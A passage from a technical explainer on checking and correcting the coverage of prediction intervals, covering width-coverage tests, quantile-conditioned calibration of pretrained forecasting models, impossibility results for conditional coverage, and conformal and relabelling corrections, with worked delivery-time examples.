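Feldman and colleagues check whether an interval's width is independent of whether it covers the outcome. The two are independent if intervals cover 90% of outcomes whatever the inputs are, because narrow and wide intervals then have the same coverage. The simplest test is the correlation between width and a variable that is 1 if the interval covers the outcome and 0 if not. Suppose a model's 80% intervals cover 70% of outcomes on the quiet route, where they are narrow, and 90% on the bridge route, where they are wide. Overall coverage is exactly 80%, but the correlation is 0.25. Feldman and colleagues also use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect nonlinear relationships.

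In simulated data with a noisy minority group, the neural network's intervals were about four times as wide for the minority as for the majority, yet coverage was lower for the minority. An analyst who saw only the widths would have thought that the network had adapted well.

This check can't detect wrong quantiles when all intervals have the same width. There is no variation in width to correlate, so the constant-width intervals of Braun and colleagues scored zero on both measures. The model that ignores the route would also pass.

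The other check groups forecasts by the predicted quantile. Across all forecasts where a model puts its 10% quantile near a given value, 10% of outcomes should fall at or below that quantile. This property is called quantile-conditioned calibration. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests the 14 pretrained forecasting models for it, with striking results for some that look well calibrated.

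On hourly air pollution data, Moirai-Small had a pooled PCE of only 1.5 points. But when the predicted 10% quantile was in the highest fifth of its range, 27% of outcomes fell below it. In the lowest fifth, only about 2% did. For predicted pollution peaks, a city that used the 10% quantile as a floor would find it too high more than a quarter of the time.

Another model, Chronos-T5-Small, erred in the opposite direction on road traffic. When it predicted congestion, 29% of actual speeds were above its 90% quantile instead of 10%. In both cases the forecasts were too extreme, with peaks turning out lower than predicted and traffic jams milder. Errors of the opposite sign at the other end of the range kept average coverage close to nominal.

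The paper estimates these errors by fitting a non-decreasing curve of coverage against the predicted value. This avoids choosing groups by hand, but it misses errors where coverage falls as the predicted value rises. If a model covers all outcomes when its predicted median is low and none when it is high, the fitted curve is flat at 50% and the estimated error is zero.

The model that ignores the route also passes this check. It predicts 40.3 minutes for every order, so all orders fall into one group, and 90% of them arrive within that time. A check based on predictions can catch a model that uses its inputs wrongly, but not one that ignores them. Catching that requires checking coverage across input values or comparing pinball losses.

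### Errors that cancel between forecast steps

The time series evaluation also proves how its error measures are ordered. For any model,

pooled error ≤ average error per forecast step ≤ average quantile-conditioned error ≤ quantile-conditioned error at the worst step.

The proof uses the fact that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. If coverage is 10 points too high one hour ahead and 10 points too low two hours ahead, the pooled gap is zero but the average absolute gap per step is 10 points. Each successive measure in the chain prevents one more kind of cancellation, first between steps and then between forecasts with different predicted values.

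For the forecasting model TiRex, the four errors were 5.0, 8.0, 11.6 and 18.0 points, averaged over the 55 dataset configurations. Some of this increase is noise, so each gap was compared with what chance would produce. The test for the effect of the predicted value, for example, shuffled the records of hits and misses between series and left the predictions in place. Subtracting the noise removed about half of TiRex's increase from 8.0 to 11.6 points. Over all models and datasets with at least two series, the effect of the predicted value was significant in 65% of cases and the difference between steps in 82%, compared with about 5% if there were no such effects.

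Coverage errors at different forecast steps can cancel almost completely when pooled. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small's pooled coverage was off by only 0.8 points, but its coverage varied with the time of day and was off by as much as 38 points at some hours. Measured separately at each of the 48 forecast steps, the error averaged 9.8 points. Someone planning for a particular hour of the next day would face the full error for that hour.

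### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every input

All the checks so far can miss something, so a method that guarantees the right coverage for each input would help. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are meant to be right 95% of the time. If 4% of patients are under 25, the doctor could be wrong about every one of them and still reach 95% overall by being right about 99% of the others.

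If a method guarantees at least 95% coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, except at values that occur with positive probability (Vovk, 2012; Lei and Wasserman, 2014). A continuous input, such as an exact distance of 3.2174 km, almost never appears twice. The outcomes at that distance could differ from those at all neighbouring distances, and no finite sample can rule this out, so a method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for it.

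Barber and colleagues then ask for less: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method achieves this by building intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage, which miss at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one group with 10% of the cases, that group's miss rate is at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. For normal noise with the same spread everywhere, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Their main theorem shows that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better if the inputs are continuous.

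The theorem rules out guaranteeing conditional coverage without an assumption such as smoothness. A network can still learn accurate conditional quantiles, and if the distribution changes smoothly with the inputs, some methods approach the right conditional coverage as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes similar limits for inference on a conditional mean or median. Chung and colleagues note that, without assumptions, one typically cannot verify from a finite dataset that coverage is right at each input.

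Guarantees become possible again when the analyst fixes the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. They are also possible for flexible families of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. For these families, Barber and colleagues show that the intervals can be nearly as narrow as the guarantee allows if there are many more cases than inputs. With more than twice as many inputs as cases, a slightly stricter form of the guarantee is no easier to achieve than the one for arbitrary groups. The restaurant could therefore guarantee 90% coverage on each of its two routes without assuming anything about delivery times, but not for every combination of address, hour and weather.

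## Does correcting the coverage make the uncertainty estimates reliable?

Correcting the coverage makes the estimates reliable on average, as long as new cases resemble the data used for the correction. For example, a restaurant can add minutes to every delivery quote until 90% of its orders arrive within the quoted time, without retraining the network or finding out why it was wrong. But the late deliveries may still go mostly to the same customers.

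### Fitting at a shifted level

If a model fitted at the 90% level covers only 86% of new outcomes, an analyst can fit it at a higher level instead. For linear models, the under-coverage formula shows how much higher. With d inputs, n training cases and κ = d/n, a fit at level α covers about α − (α − ½)·κ of new outcomes. Setting this equal to the target τ and solving for α gives

α = (τ − κ/2) / (1 − κ).

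With ten training cases per input variable, κ is 0.1, and reaching 90% coverage requires a nominal level α of 0.85/0.9, or 94.4%. Overfitting then lowers coverage by 4.4 points, to 90%.

As the number of training cases per input falls, the formula raises α until it reaches the maximum of 100%, which happens at five cases per input for a 90% target and at fifty for a 99% target. Gibbs and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a search for the level whose leave-one-out coverage is closest to the target. On simulated linear data, the search restored 90% coverage when there were at least ten training cases per input. With fewer, coverage was below 90% at every level.

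This limit comes from the geometry of the fit. At the highest levels, the fitted quantile lies on or above every training case and touches d + 1 of them. If we left out one of these d + 1 cases and refitted, the new fit would usually pass below it. So even this extreme fit covers only slightly more than 1 − (d + 1)/n of new outcomes, which is a little over 80% with five training cases per input variable.

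Gibbs and colleagues overcome the limit by adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. They try several penalty strengths and find the best level for each. Among the combinations that reach the target, they keep the one whose misses are least related to any single input. Changing the penalty without changing the level can also restore coverage, but it usually shrinks the weights too much.

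### Leave-one-out coverage from a single fit

The search over many levels is fast because a single quantile regression at each level is enough to compute the leave-one-out coverage. The solution assigns each training case a number η, called its dual variable, which equals τ if the case lies above the fit and −(1 − τ) if it lies below. A case exactly on the fit can have any value in between, and in a model with an unpenalised intercept the values sum to zero. Gibbs and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out fit covers a case when its η is negative and misses it when its η is positive.

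Fitting the 85% quantile to the ten recorded delivery times without any inputs gives 38 minutes. The eight shorter deliveries each have η = −0.15, and the 52-minute delivery has η = 0.85. These add up to −0.35, so the 38-minute delivery must have η = 0.35 for all ten values to sum to zero. Two of the ten values are positive, so the leave-one-out coverage is 80%, while the training coverage is 90%. Refitting without the 38-minute delivery confirms that it is not covered, because the 85% quantile of the other nine is 33 minutes.

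The two coverages can differ only in the cases that the fit passes through exactly, because training coverage counts all of those as covered. The proof requires a continuous outcome and either a little noise in the inputs or a small penalty, but the shortcut was also accurate in experiments that did not enforce these conditions.

The shortcut does not work for a whole neural network, because it relies on a convex loss. An analyst could apply it to the last layer alone, but the hidden layers would still have been trained on the case the calculation leaves out.

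Gibbs and colleagues also tested two other corrections. One fixes the intercept at a chosen constant and refits the weights. Without a penalty, it fails when there are many inputs, because the refitted weights compensate for the constant. The other modifies the method that adds the new case to the training data with a guessed outcome. The exact version uses a random cut-off, and with 40 inputs and 200 cases its miss rate ranged from about half to twice the target, depending on the draw. They replaced the random cut-off with a fixed one computed from the dual variables of the training data.

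On the crime and news datasets, all the corrections brought the 90% intervals close to nominal coverage, but the intervals differed a great deal in ways that average coverage does not show. With many inputs, the randomised method's median interval was up to twice as long as the shifted level's. The shifted level and the constant gave the shortest intervals, but their misses were more closely related to individual inputs than those of the fixed cut-off. The fixed cut-off had longer intervals and needs extra computation for every new case.

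### Adding a constant from held-out data

Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, works with any model, including a neural network. For an 80% interval, the steps are:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside n calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score, which is the distance by which its outcome falls outside the predicted interval. If the outcome is inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.
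3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is 0.8·(n + 1) rounded up. Call it t.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by t. If t is negative, the interval shrinks.

The delivery network that uses one spread for all trips predicts an 80% interval from 32 to 50 minutes for an 8 km trip. A delivery that takes 53 minutes scores 3, and one that takes 35 minutes scores −3. If nine calibration deliveries score −8, −6, −5, −3, −2, −1, 2, 3 and 7, then k is 8 and t is 3. The 8 km interval becomes 29 to 53 minutes, and every other interval also grows by 3 minutes at each end.

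If a tenth delivery is similar to the other nine, its score has an 80% chance of ranking among the first eight of the ten, by the ranking argument used earlier. The new interval covers the delivery when that happens. The 80% chance does not depend on how good the network is.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases, the true coverage of a corrected 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 cases by about 1 point. If the calibration set is too small, k is larger than n and the interval must be infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

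The calibration cases also can't be used for training, although setting them aside can be worthwhile. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, Park, Park and Chang (2026) found that, with a fixed number of labelled cases, moving more of them from training to calibration could improve marginal coverage even though the point predictions became less accurate.

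### Relabelling the levels

The other common correction, isotonic relabelling, keeps the network's predicted values and changes the levels attached to them. It measures the coverage of each quantile on a calibration set and fits a non-decreasing curve to the results. If the quantiles are in order, the measured coverages never decrease from one level to the next, so the curve passes through all of them.

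The delivery network's 80% quantile covers 76.6% of deliveries and its 90% quantile covers 86.0%, so the quantile that covers 80% should lie about 36% of the way from the first to the second. For an 8 km trip, the network's two quantiles are 46.9 and 50.0 minutes. The corrected 80% quantile is therefore 48.0 minutes, but the true one is 50.3 minutes. None of the network's outputs reaches 90% coverage, so the method cannot supply a 90% quantile without extrapolating.

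This correction also works whatever the network has learned. Let C(t) be the overall coverage of the network's quantile at level t. To obtain a 90% quantile, the analyst finds the t where C(t) = 0.9 and uses the quantile at that level, which by definition covers 90%. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, give the version for a finite calibration set. With N calibration cases, one form of relabelling gives a coverage of exactly ⌈τ(N + 1)⌉/(N + 1). They also built relabelling into training, which improved the likelihood of the test outcomes on most of 57 datasets. They still had to relabel again on separate data, because the guarantee does not hold for cases the network has trained on.

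Adding a constant and relabelling can affect individual cases differently. The next table compares the two corrections for the 90% quantile of two networks from earlier examples, assuming unlimited calibration data and that each network can output any level.

| Network and trips | Before | Constant added | Levels relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spread for all trips: 2 km | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
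| 5 km | 85.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 8 km | 79.3% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| All trips | 86.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Spread 20% too small on each route: quiet route | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| Bridge route | 84.7% | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| Both routes | 84.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The second network's spread is too small by the same factor everywhere, so relabelling fixes it completely. Adding 1.6 minutes for every order is too much for the quiet route and too little for the bridge. The first network does not capture the difference between short and long trips, and neither correction can add it.

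### Reading a table made after correction

A coverage table made after one of these corrections will usually be close to nominal, even for the model that ignores its inputs, so readers can learn little about the network from it. The table from before the correction and the size of the correction are more informative. If a network needs its 94.5% output to cover 90% of outcomes, that output misses 10% of outcomes instead of the nominal 5.5%, which is nearly twice as many.

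The corrected table mainly tests whether the calibration cases resemble the test cases. If they do, and each set has 1,000 independent cases, coverage at the 90% level will fall between about 87.4% and 92.6% about 95% of the time. A gap of 5 points from 90% would suggest that the data changed between the two sets. It is worth first checking that the two sets were separate, because a correction fitted to the test cases gives nominal coverage automatically.

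### Correction of pretrained forecasting models

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested relabelling on its 14 models and the 42 dataset configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. It fitted one map per model and dataset on the earliest 20% of each series' windows and measured the errors on the later windows. Where each series had only one window, it held out 20% of the series instead. The table shows the change in three errors, ordered from least to most demanding.

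| Model | Pooled error | Error per forecast step | Quantile-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 (base) | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Moirai-Small | −9% | −4% | −2% |
| All 14 models | −37% | −19% | −15% |

Models with a large general error gained the most from correction. In one case, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle covered 77% of outcomes before correction and 91% afterwards. But Sundial's pooled error started at about 15 percentage points, so after a 58% reduction it was still roughly 6 points, which is more than TiRex's error without correction.

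The correction reduced the error per forecast step for 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of the four tested ways of fitting the map for each combination in hindsight would have raised this share to only 63%, because all four estimate the same coverage curve.

Isotonic relabelling and Platt scaling differ when a user needs levels outside the fitted range. In the evaluation, the maps were fitted on the 10% to 90% levels and applied to the 99% level. Isotonic relabelling raised the average error from 5.3 to 10.6 points because its curve is flat beyond the last fitted level. Platt scaling, whose curve continues into the tails, reduced the error to 2.7 points.

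### Why one map cannot repair every forecast step

Suppose a forecast's 90% quantile covers 96% of outcomes one day ahead and 80% of outcomes one week ahead. Coverage is 6 points too high at the first step and 10 points too low at the second, so the average error per step is 8 points. Pooled coverage is 88%, an error of 2 points.

No single map can bring the average error below 3 points, even though some map makes the pooled error zero. A single map replaces the 90% output with the same new output at both steps. If the new output is higher, coverage for the one-day forecast remains at least 6 points too high, so the average error is at least 3 points. If it is lower, coverage for the one-week forecast remains at least 10 points too low, so the average error is at least 5 points.

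*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves a general version of this result. Under any single map, the average error per step is at least half the difference between the original per-step and pooled errors, which is (8 − 2)/2 = 3 in the example. The effect also appears on real data in Moirai-Small's hourly traffic forecasts, whose errors at different times of day cancelled when pooled. Relabelling raised their average error per step from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

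For a typical model, however, this limit accounts for only part of the error that remains after correction. TiRex's per-step error was only 3 points above its pooled error, so the minimum error is 1.5 points, far below what remained.

According to another part of the theorem, removing the pooled error can raise the quantile-conditioned error by almost 50 points. The proof uses two kinds of case with the same predicted median. Outcomes of one kind always fall below it, and outcomes of the other nearly always fall above it. Because the predictions are identical, the check groups all the cases together, measures about 50% coverage and finds almost no error. Relabelling moves to a level where the two kinds have different predictions, so the check separates them and finds 100% coverage in one group and 0% in the other. The coverage of each kind hardly changed, so the correction mostly exposed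 an error that the check had missed.

Fitting a separate map for each forecast step would avoid the limit, but it needs far more data. A configuration with 50 windows has about ten for calibration, which is too few to estimate the coverage of a 90% quantile at each step.

### Correction of pretrained tabular models

Zhao and colleagues applied nine conformal methods to seven pretrained tabular models and to BART, the tree-based method whose intervals covered too many outcomes. They used half of each test set for the correction and the other half for evaluation.

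Conformalized quantile regression brought BART's coverage close to 90% and made its intervals considerably narrower. It changed the seven pretrained models much less, because most already had close to nominal coverage. All seven still had narrower intervals than BART, so the correction did not make up for a weaker model.

Coverage in the worst slab of each dataset often fell after the correction, most of all for BART. BART's wide intervals had provided a margin in the regions it predicted badly, and narrowing every interval by the same amount removed some of that margin.

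Five of the nine methods let the size of the correction vary with the inputs, which should help with this problem. Zhao and colleagues compared all nine on 32 combinations of model and nominal level. Six methods clearly reduced the marginal error in 24 to 27 combinations. No method clearly reduced the worst-slab error in more than 10 combinations, and the method that gives every case the same interval width increased it in 30. One of the adaptive methods also produced many infinite intervals.

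Park and colleagues report better results. Their regions contain the most likely outcomes up to a certain share of the predicted probability, and they use the calibration set to choose that share. In one simulated example with a 95% target, the chosen share was 96.8%. Compared with uncorrected regions, theirs had smaller average coverage errors across inputs in simulations, and smaller group errors in most comparisons on real data. These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues, because if a model's spread is too small everywhere, widening it improves coverage for most groups and therefore on average, but coverage for the worst group can remain poor.

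### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely. If roadworks add five minutes to every trip after calibration, the corrected quotes will be too short.

Coverage can also drop when the mix of distances changes, even if delivery times at each distance stay the same, because the correction only fixes average coverage for the original mix. The corrected network with one spread covers 90% when 2, 5 and 8 km trips are equally common. If the restaurant starts serving a distant suburb and 80% of its orders then come from 8 km away, coverage falls to 85.6%. The true conditional quantiles would still cover 90%.

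The forecasting evaluation gives a rough estimate of how much such changes weaken the correction. Relabelling reduced the pooled error by 67% when *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* drew the calibration windows at random, but by 37% when it used the earliest ones. For TiRex, the reductions were 58% and 16%. A random draw mixes past and future, which is impossible in real forecasting, so the smaller figures are the realistic ones. A team could refit the map as new outcomes arrive, although each refit would have less data if it used only recent windows.

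The guarantee also fails if the calibration cases have already influenced the network, for instance because an analyst used them to decide when to stop training. The network then predicts them better than it predicts new cases, so the correction is too small. Users of a large pretrained model may be unable to tell whether its training data included their calibration series.

Pretrained tabular models require one more condition, because they can process many cases at once and a prediction may depend on the other cases in the batch. Park and colleagues therefore submit the calibration and test cases together and assume that reordering the cases reorders the predictions without changing them. If the model treated the two sets differently, their scores would not be comparable.
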